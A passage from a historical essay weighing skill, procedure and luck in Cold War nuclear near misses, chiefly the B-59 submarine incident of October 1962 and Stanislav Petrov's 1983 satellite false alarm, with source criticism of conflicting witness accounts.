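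A recent dispute in *Arms Control Today* concerned how much protection the president adds as the last layer. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, listed safeguards on American missiles, including manual locks and the ability of each launch centre to send an order that blocks a launch. He also noted that the Air Force studies how someone might cause an unauthorized launch. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2024), in *The Author Responds*, replied that he had been writing about a different danger, a launch that the president authorizes by mistake. The president might have less than ten minutes, and Strategic Command would press for a launch if it believed the attack was real. Locks and codes cannot stop such a launch, because the order would be genuine. The president would also rely on the same warning data and military assessment as everyone earlier in the chain,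 so a fault that had misled them would probably mislead the president too.

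## The view that luck did much of the work

Supporters of a third view accept that some officers judged well and that procedure often worked, but they do not think anyone can rely on either. They argue that the outcomes also depended on circumstances nobody controlled, such as who was on duty, what else happened that day, and how much fuel an aircraft had left.

Fuel limits, rather than a refused order or a warning procedure, helped end another incident on 27 October 1962, the day of the dispute aboard B-59. An American U-2 spy plane had flown to the North Pole to collect air samples from a Soviet nuclear test. The northern lights made it hard for the pilot, Charles Maultsby, to steer by the stars, and he strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters followed him for 300 miles before they had to refuel. Two American fighters took off to escort him home, carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles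 because of the crisis alert. Maultsby ran out of fuel but glided clear of Soviet airspace. Chatham House recounts the incident in its 2014 study and quotes a letter in which Khrushchev told Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step".

### Sagan on accidents in careful organisations

Scott Sagan provided the theory behind this view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear forces that draws on formerly classified records. The book opens by comparing two theories of accidents. Purcell (1999), an anaesthetist reviewing it for a medical journal, thought the comparison was also relevant to health workers in large organisations.

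According to high reliability theory, a well-run organisation can operate a dangerous technology with almost no accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what this takes: several independent channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to a problem, a strong safety culture, constant training, and learning from accidents and near misses. Harold Brown's confidence in "human safeguards" after the NORAD alerts rested on similar ideas.

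The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory concerns systems whose parts interact in ways no designer foresaw, and in which trouble spreads too quickly for people to step in. He argued that small failures in such a system will eventually combine into a large one. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

Maultsby's flight fits Perrow's theory. Giving the fighters nuclear missiles made sense if Soviet bombers were coming, and the air-sampling mission had nothing to do with Cuba. Together, these decisions meant that a navigation error sent pilots with nuclear weapons toward a possible fight. Sagan wrote that the only remaining control on those weapons was "the discipline of the individual pilots".

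Redundancy, meaning spare equipment and duplicate checks, is the usual remedy for unreliable parts. Sagan concluded that it had not made the arsenal safe. One possible reason is that a second warning channel reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose two independent channels each miss one real attack in 100 and each give a false alarm on one quiet night in 100. If either channel can trigger a response, the system will miss only one attack in 10,000 but raise a false alarm on about two quiet nights in 100. If both must agree, it will miss about two attacks in 100 but raise a false alarm on only one quiet night in 10,000. Forces that fear a surprise attack have a strong reason to let either channel start at least the early precautions.

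Backup equipment can also make a false alarm look more threatening to the other side. During the November 1979 alert, the president's emergency command plane, meant to replace command posts destroyed in an attack, took off without him. Soviet observers could have seen this as preparation for war. Journalists later asked Pentagon officials whether American precautions during a false alarm might cause a "chain reaction" on the Soviet side. The National Security Archive quotes an unnamed defence official who could only "hope" that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

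High reliability theory also depends on organisations learning from near misses, and Sagan doubted that military organisations did so. A caught false alarm shows that one safeguard worked, but also that something earlier failed, and officials have an obvious reason to stress the success. Sagan complained that they blamed a 46-cent chip, or a person who inserted the wrong tape, for symptoms of "more serious problems" in the design of the command system. The tape story was also inaccurate, since the cause was test software, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

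NORAD did learn something, however. It sent up ten fighters during the November alert and none the following June, and in 1980 it changed its rules on the evidence needed to support a launch on warning.

Sagan's theory also has a weakness, which is that its prediction has no date. According to a summary of his book, a serious accident will occur "over the long run" unless the nuclear posture changes radically. More than 30 years have passed, but no length of time without an accident could refute this, so the support for it has to come from the details of the near misses. Doubts about high reliability theory don't automatically support Sagan's theory either. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that high reliability researchers' conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems, but they propose a systems approach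 to safety instead of either theory.

### If the timing had been worse

Sagan thought nervous officials might have launched the bombers, or gone further, if the alerts of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a crisis. These two coincidences are not equally likely.

The false data misled people for only minutes, so an overlap with a missile test would have been rare even if the Soviet Union tested often. If test missiles were in flight for 50 hours a year (an invented figure), a brief false alarm at a random moment would have about a 1 in 175 chance of coinciding with a test flight.

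A crisis lasts for days or weeks and may itself cause false alarms, because forces on alert do unfamiliar things in a hurry. Warning systems gave false alarms during the Cuban missile crisis, some of them involving NORAD, although hardly anyone knew about them for many years. They show that the coincidence Sagan feared, a false alarm during a crisis, had already happened, but his opponents can point out that none of them led to a launch.

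### What makes an outcome lucky

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, defines nuclear luck in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020). He observes that political and military leaders have long acknowledged it, while scholars have left it out of their explanations. CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, a European Commission summary of his research project, describes a method for analysing incidents in which factors beyond human control, such as technical failures and violations of protocol, prevented a catastrophe.

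On this approach, an outcome is lucky to the extent that the controls did not secure it, which is different from being improbable. A driver who crosses a junction at a red light without looking will usually survive, but this is still luck because nothing the driver did made the crossing safe. A pilot who lands safely after losing both engines has done something improbable, mostly through skill. Calling the outcome of the Cold War lucky therefore does not imply that nuclear war was likely. The chance may have been small in every incident, but for reasons partly outside anyone's control. Pelopidas makes the moderate claim that the world avoided unwanted explosions "also thanks to luck".

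If violations of protocol count as luck, the people praised by supporters of the first view become evidence for the third. Petrov, according to Chatham House, was covering a supervisor's shift on the night of the alarm. If he broke the rules, the people who wrote them deserve no credit for the result, however carefully he thought. Supporters of the first view can answer that armed forces could choose and train officers for independent judgement, which would make a good outcome depend less on luck.

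Retired leaders sometimes speak freely of luck. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who had advised Kennedy during the missile crisis, credited luck for its outcome in a 1969 magazine article. Serving officials have more reason to claim control, because governments want allies, opponents and their own public to see them as responsible nuclear powers. After the alert of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Pentagon drafted a reply that called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and maintained that American forces were under reliable control. Marshall Shulman at the State Department thought the wording "gratuitously insulting". But officials would have found it hard to admit to an adversary that they had been lucky, whatever they believed in private.

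Some of the confidence may be sincere. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas examines three failures to learn from scholarship on the limits of predicting and controlling nuclear crises. He finds some sources of this overconfidence especially pronounced in France, and considers the problem more pressing now that the last senior witness of the missile crisis has died. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, a 2026 article largely about newer nuclear powers, lists among the biases that affect leaders the "illusion of validity", the tendency to trust a judgement more than the evidence warrants. A leader who has come through one crisis safely may be especially prone to it. But Kalanyos, in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, studied the two scares of 1983 and concluded that an experience of luck can make decision-makers more careful, though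 presumably only if they recognize it as luck.

### The Chatham House cases

Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* collects 13 cases of near nuclear use. Four date from October and November 1962: the Soviet submarines, Maultsby's flight, the alert of British bombers, and a false warning that appeared to come from a Western spy in Moscow. The others are Israel's deliberations during the 1973 war, the NORAD alerts of 1979 and 1980, Petrov's alarm, Able Archer, the failed Soviet coup of 1991, a Norwegian research rocket that Russian radar operators mistook for a Trident missile in 1995, and the India–Pakistan crises of 1999 and 2001–2002.

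The study includes only cases in which nuclear use "was contemplated and nearly occurred owing to misjudgment and misperception". It therefore leaves out accidents with nuclear weapons. It also omits the Berlin crisis of 1961, on the ground that deliberate hedging by both sides, rather than misperception, drove the escalation.

Some of the 13 cases do not fit this test well. During the missile crisis, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told his commanders to avoid any step that might alarm the Soviet Union, but there is no sign that Britain nearly used a nuclear weapon. In 1973, according to a former Israeli government aide, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. The proposal was deliberate, and Meir had the authority to reject it. The study also dates the night-time telephone call to Brzezinski to June 1980, but the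 National Security Archive dates it to November 1979.

The false warning of 1962 is the most instructive case, because two people received the same signal and responded differently. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a code for an imminent Soviet attack: two telephone calls a minute apart, each with three short breaths. The calls came after his arrest. Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, guessed correctly that the Soviet authorities had broken the code, and he did not report the warning, although he was supposed to. Penkovsky's CIA handler did report it. His superiors made further checks, which led to the capture and expulsion of an American diplomat but not to war. This suggests that Cowell's silence was not what averted disaster.

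The study infers from its cases that the risk of inadvertent use was higher than people had thought, though it concedes that nobody will ever know exactly how close the world came. The cases are evidence against the view that the risk was practically zero, but they cannot be used to calculate how high it was. The researchers also warn that their list may include only a fraction of such incidents, because governments keep them secret.

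These stories still circulate in policy debates. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) condensed the study into a list for general readers. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) calls near misses and accidents "a fact of life" because humans are imperfect. In May 2026, the news agency IPS (2026) reported on a meeting about the lessons of close calls at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) is more cautious, counting only a handful of crises since 1945 in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible, too few for forecasters to calibrate their estimates.

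### Whether luck is only a name for ignorance

Critics reply that "luck" may only describe gaps in what historians know about the safeguards. Someone who knows that one officer rejected an alarm, but doesn't know about the command posts above him, will naturally think that everything depended on him. As records come out, they may reveal more checks and make chance seem less important. The CIA half of the Penkovsky story and Podvig's account of the command posts above Petrov both have this effect.

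But secrecy can hide failures as well as safeguards. The United States and Britain have released more about their near misses than other nuclear powers, so incidents elsewhere are probably missing from lists of near misses. Historians can also support a claim of luck without relying on ignorance if they identify a particular factor that affected the outcome, show that nobody had arranged it, and give some reason to doubt that a later check would have had the same effect.

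Maultsby's escape meets the first two conditions, since nobody had planned for the Soviet fighters to run short of fuel. It is much less clear whether a clash over Alaska or Siberia would have led to nuclear war. Luck may have helped with the timing of the 1979 and 1980 alerts, but discovering the errors does not count as luck under this test, because the system's designers had arranged for officers to check the sensor data.

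### Where the three views part

Supporters of the three views disagree on five points, and the evidence on each is different.

- They disagree about the facts of individual cases, such as how close the captain of B-59 came to firing.
- They disagree about what would have happened if the officer had chosen differently. On the third view, whether a later check would have worked depended on conditions that might easily have been different.
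- They explain the officers' reasoning differently. An officer may reject a warning through unusual insight, through ordinary training, or because the alarm happened to look implausible. Only the first explanation makes it important which officer was on duty.
- They draw different lessons from the selection of cases. Defenders of procedure count every alarm that ended safely as a success. Pelopidas objects to a "survivability bias" in scholarship, since nobody would be writing calmly about these incidents if one of them had ended in a general nuclear war.
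- They differ on how far the lesson holds when there is less time. The officers of 1979 and 1983 had minutes to compare a warning with other evidence. Bruce Blair thought that the American option to launch under attack had already weakened the requirement to confirm an attack first, and Chatham House recommends arrangements that give leaders more time. If decisions must take seconds, neither an independent-minded officer nor a second command post may have a chance to intervene.

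## What happened aboard the submarine B-59 in October 1962

American deck logs cover the hunt for B-59 on 27 October 1962, but nobody published an account from inside the submarine until 1995.

### The hunt

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Soviet Arctic coast on the night of 1 October, bound for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, close to the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and a special officer to look after it. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) compares Russian submariners' recollections with the US Navy's logs and reports. The submarines' orders required an average speed of ten knots, about twice the speed at which they could stay hidden.

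The submarines coped badly with warm water. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the text of a talk he gave in Moscow in October 1997, Arkhipov recalled temperatures of 50°C in the compartments and up to 65°C around the diesel engines. Carbon dioxide rose to several times the normal level, and sailors fainted at their posts. Drent puts the fresh water ration at about one cup per man per day.

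Contact with Moscow was poor. To receive orders, a submarine had to come up and raise an antenna at a fixed hour, which was mid-afternoon off Cuba, when American aircraft could easily see it. Sending messages was also difficult, and another of the submarines, B-36, needed 48 attempts to get one report through. The officers followed the crisis by listening to American radio stations. Arkhipov said they could tell from the broadcasts that the situation was tense, but learned only after they got home that it had been on the verge of war. This is hard to reconcile with the best-known version of the story, in which the captain thinks war may already have begun.

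A patrol aircraft spotted B-59 on 25 October, about 350 miles southwest of Bermuda. Early on 27 October, a plane from the aircraft carrier *Randolph* found it again. More planes, then helicopters, then three destroyers followed it and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface.

The US Navy had devised a signal for the blockade in which four or five harmless explosions meant that a submarine should surface and steer east. Washington sent the procedure to Moscow, but accounts differ on whether Moscow passed it on to its submarines. Drent, relying on a popular history by the retired American officer Peter Huchthausen, believes that Moscow broadcast it on 25 October and that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, had it. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the Soviet commanders told interviewers that they never received it. If Savitsky had received it, he had good reason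 to doubt that the explosions were an attack.

Some of the charges may also have been louder than the procedure intended. John Peterson, a former lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, said in 2002 that his crew resented being limited to practice charges. He said they packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which kept the grenades from going off until the cardboard fell apart deep underwater. His account appears in a 2022 press article that the National Security Archive reproduced. Drent suggests, more simply, that the last explosions sounded stronger because the destroyers were directly overhead.

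B-59 surfaced that evening with its batteries nearly empty. An American crew asked its name by flashing light, and the Soviet crew answered "Korabl X", or "ship X". Five destroyers surrounded the submarine, and aircraft flew over with bright lights to take photographs. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear weapon. Two days later, with its batteries charged, B-59 dived without warning and escaped.

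### Two versions of the captain's order

Vadim Orlov led the nine-man team on B-59 that intercepted American radio traffic. He was 25 and new to long submarine patrols. The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi interviewed him for a newspaper article in 1995 and a book in 2002. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, the National Security Archive's translation of a passage from the book, places the crisis while the submarine was still underwater.

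After about four hours of explosions, Orlov recalled, something stronger than a grenade went off, and the crew thought it was the end. Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff, lost his temper and summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo. He ordered him to prepare it, shouting that the war might already have started and that they would sink the Americans even if they died doing it. But Savitsky "was able to rein in his wrath". He consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov did not report what either man advised, and by his account Savitsky deserves some of the credit for the decision not to fire.

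In the other version, B-59 had already surfaced, and Arkhipov was standing with Savitsky on the conning tower, the raised structure from which officers keep watch. In his 1997 talk, Arkhipov described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and firing more than 300 shells. One plane switched on its searchlights a moment before it opened fire. The light blinded Savitsky so badly that he could not give orders, and when he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine.

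Arkhipov then told his audience that the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive. Once they were underwater, he said, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or around them.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded B-4, another of the four submarines, described the incident to the historian Svetlana Savranskaya in July 2012. The National Security Archive (2022) published a summary of the interview. In Ketov's account, Savitsky panicked, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get down the narrow stairway because the signalling officer and his equipment were in the way. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

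Two more of B-59's officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, left recollections that the historian Serhii Plokhy used in his book *Nuclear Folly*. Peace News, summarising Plokhy, reports that both remembered Savitsky ordering the torpedo readied while the submarine was underwater, then changing his mind. Leonenko also described the panic on the surface, but placed the men differently. In his account, Savitsky had reached the control room and was preparing to fire at the destroyer *Cony*, and the signalling officer got stuck behind him. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw the *Cony* flashing an apology for the aircraft's behaviour and shouted down to stop.

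| Witness | Where he was that night | When he gave his account | What he could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov | Aboard B-59, leading the radio intercept team | Published in 1995 and 2002 | Events below deck, but not on the conning tower |
| Vasily Arkhipov | On the conning tower with Savitsky | October 1997, the year before he died | Everything on the tower |
| Ryurik Ketov | Commanding B-4, elsewhere in the Atlantic | July 2012 | Nothing aboard B-59 |
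| Anatoly Leonenko | Aboard B-59, commanding a torpedo unit | After Orlov's story was public | Events below deck, but not on the tower |
| Viktor Mikhailov | Aboard B-59, heading the navigation group | After Orlov's story was public | Events below deck, but not on the tower |
| Gary Slaughter | On the *Cony*, as a signaller | Quoted in Plokhy's book | The aircraft and the light signals, but nothing inside B-59 |

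Savitsky had died by the time of the 1997 conference. Arkhipov, the only one of these witnesses who stood beside him on the tower, said Savitsky could not give any orders. But Ketov, who was on another submarine, said Savitsky gave two orders. Leonenko's account ends with the crew closing the torpedo tube doors, which suggests they had started to carry out an order that Ketov said never reached them.

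The gunfire is doubtful too. Drent calls the story that Tracker carrier planes strafed the water "not credible", because Trackers had no machine guns and the pilots did not mention firing in their reports. In Plokhy's account, the aircraft was a Neptune. Slaughter remembered the Neptune dropping incendiary devices, which gave off blinding flashes, to trigger its cameras. Men who had just come up from a dark submarine could easily have mistaken these for shots, so Savitsky's fright is believable whether or not anyone fired.

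Savitsky may have lost control twice, once underwater and once on the tower, as Leonenko remembered, or the veterans may have attached one outburst to two different moments. The accounts also differ in how much of the outcome they attribute to Arkhipov. If Ketov or Leonenko is right, a blocked stairway gave Arkhipov time to act, and in Leonenko's account an American signaller gave him the evidence he needed.

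### Did three officers have to agree?

A press report described a three-man vote, based on what Orlov said at the 2002 Havana conference. Orlov does not mention this vote in his recollections in Mozgovoi's book, nor does he say there that Maslennikov wanted to fire.

Sources disagree on whether the rules required a third officer's consent. Savranskaya, a leading expert on the evidence, told a journalist in 2022 that two other officers would have had to confirm any order from Savitsky. But the rules that Drent found in the books by Mozgovoi and Huchthausen contain no such requirement. Popular accounts also differ on which submarines it covered. National Geographic applies it to every captain in the group, while others say that B-59 needed a third consent only because Arkhipov was aboard.

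The written orders seem to have been strict. Arkhipov quoted an instruction that allowed the crew to use conventional weapons on the orders of the navy's commander-in-chief, or if the submarine came under attack. He quoted nothing about nuclear weapons, which according to Mozgovoi required a special order from the Minister of Defence.

The captains may have received looser oral instructions before they sailed. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, they were told to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and broke through the hull. In Huchthausen's book, an admiral gives similar permission, but Huchthausen invented the dialogue, and a captain later opens secret written orders that match Mozgovoi's stricter version. Even the oral instruction would not have covered B-59, because nothing had pierced its hull, but an exhausted captain who believed he was at war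 might not have made that distinction.

Podvig explains that the Soviet military gave the crew custody of nuclear torpedoes once the weapons were on a ship. Using nuclear weapons required an order from the high command, with codes to prove it was genuine, but the weapons did not yet have locks to stop anyone from firing them without that order.

The officer in charge of the torpedo was another possible obstacle, which the popular story leaves out. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) repeats Huchthausen's account of a similar scene on B-130. Its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, and the weapon's security officer warned him that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he had never meant to use it and was trying to impress the political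 officer. Orlov did not say how the torpedo officer on B-59 responded to Savitsky's order.

Arkhipov's position made him hard to ignore, whether or not he had a formal veto. He was the brigade's chief of staff, though some retellings call him its commander, and he held the same rank as Savitsky. Drent describes the two as sharing command.

### How far to believe the story

In December 1962 the submarine commanders drafted a report for a briefing in Moscow. They complained that the American forces were a hundred times stronger than their own, and said that a torpedo had been fired at B-36 and missed. They did not mention any incident on B-59. Savranskaya thinks that Arkhipov probably drafted the text, and that the commanders meant to keep the episode secret. They had good reason to, since a captain who had nearly used a nuclear weapon without permission could have expected serious trouble,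 but the omission could also mean that the incident never happened.

Arkhipov was nearly as discreet in his 1997 talk, never mentioning that B-59 had a nuclear torpedo on board. He used the word "nuclear" only in citing the headline of Mozgovoi's 1995 article, which he attacked as part of a plan to defame Soviet commanders. The talk weakens Thomas Blanton's argument, which rests on Arkhipov's failure to deny Orlov's story, because Arkhipov plainly resented the story even though he did not rebut it. But he chose to raise the question of why the submarine had not used its weapons, and in answering it he described a captain who might have started fighting by reflex.

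Sergey Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy at Johns Hopkins University, is not persuaded by the story. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), he wrote that it rests on "contradictory oral history". In a December 2024 interview with Meduza, *'Closer now than ever'*, he said he had hoped that files released by the Russian Defence Ministry in 2022 would clarify what happened, but they contained nothing about the incident. He added that this proves nothing, since a report from the submarine might still exist.

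Radchenko also quoted an unnamed historian who had called the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions "exceedingly small". This may be Theodore Voorhees, though that is a guess based on how similar the two arguments are. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, Voorhees (2023) assessed nine published accounts of the confrontation and found many contradictions. He concluded that no participant deserves the title "the man who saved the world", and that good luck does not explain the peaceful ending either.

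Radchenko is right about the contradictions, but he understated the evidence when he told Meduza that historians have only "a piece of oral history" that Savranskaya found. Mozgovoi published Orlov's story in Russia seven years before the Havana conference, and several other men have spoken about the incident since.

Savranskaya accepts the core of the story because the accounts fit together. Arkhipov described the shock on the tower and a reflexive dive that might have followed, Ketov said that Savitsky did order a dive, and two other officers from B-59 remembered an order to prepare the torpedo. Shumkov's behaviour on B-130 makes such an order easier to believe. Savranskaya had already concluded in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (2005) that the conditions might more than once have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons.

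The accounts are not fully independent of one another. Ketov heard Arkhipov's talk in 1997, and Leonenko and Mikhailov gave their accounts after Orlov's story was public. Burr and Blanton noted in 2002 that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Ketov was one of those commanders, so either he was an exception or he had changed his mind by 2012.

Savitsky probably did order the torpedo readied, since three men who were aboard remembered it and none of them gained anything obvious by embarrassing their captain. The evidence that he ordered anyone to fire it is much weaker. The National Security Archive's 2022 introduction says he called for a launch, but the accounts it summarises describe an order to prepare the weapon.

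In the table below, a claim is "documented" if records from 1962 support it, "attested" if participants later remembered it, and "doubtful" if the support is indirect or other evidence contradicts it.

| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Each submarine carried a nuclear torpedo | Documented | A Soviet planning report of September 1962, and later testimony |
| American forces dropped signalling charges, and B-59 surfaced that evening | Documented | The destroyers' deck logs |
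| Aircraft lit up the submarine after it surfaced | Documented | Ships' logs and pilots' reports |
| Aircraft fired hundreds of shells | Doubtful | Soviet memories; the pilots' reports mention no firing |
| Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied underwater | Attested | Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov |
| He ordered it readied again on the surface | Attested, but weakly | Leonenko, and Ketov at second hand; Arkhipov said Savitsky could not give orders |
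| Arkhipov calmed him down | Attested | Leonenko, and Ketov at second hand; Orlov mentions only a consultation |
| Captains had oral permission to fire if the hull was pierced | Attested | Later testimony; the written rules were stricter |
| A launch needed the consent of two other officers | Doubtful | Savranskaya's statement; the reported rules do not mention it |
| Three officers voted and only Arkhipov refused | Doubtful | A press report from 2002; absent from Orlov's printed account |

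### What one torpedo might have set off

Savitsky might not have fired even if Arkhipov had been on another submarine. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed himself down, and with the batteries almost flat he would soon have had to surface anyway. In Arkhipov's account, it "became clear" within a couple of minutes that the plane was shooting wide, and nobody had to persuade the captain of anything. Others credit Arkhipov with preventing a nuclear war, but in his own account he did nothing to prevent one, though he may have been modest or protecting a dead colleague.

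The torpedo would probably have worked, since one of the four submarines had fired a live nuclear torpedo in an Arctic test the previous year. But it might not have reached the *Randolph*, the most valuable target. Drent puts the ship 13 miles away, or at least 21 kilometres, and the torpedo's range was 19 kilometres. The destroyers were much closer, perhaps too close for B-59 to survive the explosion. Shumkov reportedly gave that as his reason for not using B-130's torpedo: "we would go up with it if we did".

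National Geographic supposes that the Americans would have responded with nuclear depth charges. Burr and Blanton also expected a nuclear response, based on Burr's 2002 telephone interview with a retired American admiral. The carriers had nuclear depth charges on board, but it is less clear who would have decided whether to use them. The loss of one or two destroyers might not have counted as the catastrophic defeat that Eisenhower's advance instructions required, in which case Kennedy would have had to decide.

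Whether firing the torpedo would have led to a general war is guesswork. Savranskaya wrote only that a chain of inadvertent developments "could have led to catastrophic consequences". Radchenko points out that Khrushchev was horrified when Fidel Castro hinted at a nuclear strike, and that Moscow had forbidden its forces in Cuba to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear exchange at sea would also have killed few civilians, which might have made it easier for both leaders to stop there, but could also have made it easier for Kennedy to order a nuclear reply. Soviet forces had shot down an American spy plane over Cuba that day, and Kennedy was threatening to invade. Khrushchev did not yet have a hotline to tell him quickly that the submarine had acted without orders.

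Orlov himself told Savranskaya in 2002 that the greatest danger had been an accident caused by worn-out men and failing machines, not a captain deciding to fire without permission. Joseph Bouchard, an American naval officer who wrote a study of the navy's operations in the crisis, agreed, and gave an accidental torpedo launch as an example. By calming Savitsky, Arkhipov could have shortened the time in which such an accident might happen, but there would have been no order for him to refuse.

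## What Petrov decided in September 1983 and what depended on it

Unlike the officers aboard B-59, Stanislav Petrov did not control a nuclear weapon. He was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel in charge of a night shift at Serpukhov-15, the centre that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. If an alarm sounded, he could only tell his superiors whether he believed it. The consequences of his answer depended mostly on Soviet launch plans.

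### The night of 26 September

Petrov was a few hours into a 12-hour shift when, shortly after midnight Moscow time, a siren went off and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red. The computer had registered one missile leaving an American base and rated the warning as highly reliable, according to Korducki, who follows *The Dead Hand*, David Hoffman's 2009 history of the late Cold War. Petrov stood up and saw his crew looking at him in confusion. They were close to panic, he told the Associated Press in a 2015 interview, which The Times of Israel published as *32 years ago, this man saved the world*.

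Within minutes the computer reported a second launch, then three more, and a new warning, "MISSILE ATTACK", appeared. Petrov was trying to manage telephones, an intercom and flashing consoles. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) repeats Petrov's recollection that another officer shouted at him to stay calm and do his job.

The crew tested the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They also looked at pictures from the satellites and could not see a missile. Besides the sensor that fed the computer, each satellite carried several smaller telescopes that probably gave operators a wide view of the earth in infrared and visible light, according to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*. After these checks, Petrov told the command post of the early-warning army, the next level up, that the alarm was false. He was far from certain,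 and later put the chance of a real attack at about even, though he also thought that nobody would start a war with only five missiles.

Radar's part in his decision is less clear. Petrov told the Associated Press that he trusted the ground radars more than the satellites, and that they had not confirmed a launch. But a radar on Soviet territory can detect an American missile only after the missile has climbed above the horizon. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimate that the radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. The radar screens would therefore have been empty for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack too. If Petrov made his report within a few minutes, as the usual accounts imply, the lack of radar confirmation was no evidence that the alarm was false. It became good evidence only later, as he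 waited to learn whether he had been right. Sweeney writes that Petrov could relax only after about 23 minutes, when the missiles should have landed.

### Sunlight on high cloud

The satellite system, called Oko ("eye"), was new and had a poor record. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and by 1983 these charges had destroyed 11 of the 31 satellites equipped with them. The military accepted the system for full service in 1982. In September 1983 Oko had seven working satellites, two short of the planned nine.

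Podvig describes the satellites' orbits as long ellipses, from about 600 kilometres above the earth at the lowest point to 39,700 at the highest. Each satellite circled the earth twice a day and spent most of that time high over the northern hemisphere. For about six hours a day it could look across the edge of the earth at the American missile fields. It could then detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile against space, but not against the ground.

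This sideways view suited the simple sensors that Soviet industry could build, and it offered some protection against false alarms. Sunlight reflected from clouds or snow had to pass through a lot of air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed much of it. The designers also wanted several satellites watching at once, so that reflections would be unlikely to blind all of them. But with seven satellites each watching for six hours a day, an average of fewer than two were on watch at a time (7 × 6 ÷ 24 = 1.75). Forden and colleagues mention only one on duty at the time of the alarm, Cosmos 1382.

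Forden and colleagues reconstructed how the protection could have failed. High clouds have little air above them to absorb the light they reflect. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite can line up so that a cloud acts like a mirror. They calculated that a line from the satellite Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana, would have pointed straight at the sun when the siren sounded. The computer counted successive reflections from the clouds as separate launches.

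The three authors calculated the geometry but acknowledge that they guessed at the clouds. They found support in a later Soviet decision to station a satellite over the Atlantic, where it could watch the missile fields from a second direction. That satellite went into service in 1984, but Podvig's 2002 history shows that the Soviet Union had registered the position in 1981 and planned to start using it in 1982, so the decision was not simply a response to the false alarm. The Soviet investigation offers better evidence. A high-level commission reportedly concluded that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Petrov gave the same cause in Shuster's *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (2017), comparing it to a child playing with a mirror.

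One semi-official Russian history of the warning forces dates the episode to July 1983. That date is probably a mistake, though the book may be describing another of the system's false alarms. Accounts based on Petrov's interviews give September, and the alignment with the sun that Forden and colleagues found for that night would be a remarkable coincidence if the date were wrong.

### A report to superiors

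Many retellings give Petrov a power he did not have. In *The Dead Hand*, a review of Hoffman's book, Hunt writes that Petrov had ten minutes to decide whether to launch a counterattack. The National Park Service's short biography, *Stanislav Petrov*, repeats the claim that he prevented a retaliatory strike and does not mention the levels of command that would have had to order one. Shuster correctly writes that the launch decision belonged to Soviet leaders, but assumes that they would have fired as soon as Petrov confirmed the attack.

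In another common version, Petrov kept quiet. Sweeney writes that Petrov decided not to notify his superiors. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that Petrov refused to pass on the alert, and Forden, Podvig and Postol write in their article that he took "no action". But Petrov told both the Associated Press and Shuster that he had reported the alarm to his commanders as false. He later told the BBC, in 2013, that he only had to reach for the phone but could not move, which could seem to support the silent version. He was probably describing his first shock, because he also said that he sat staring at the screen for a few seconds.

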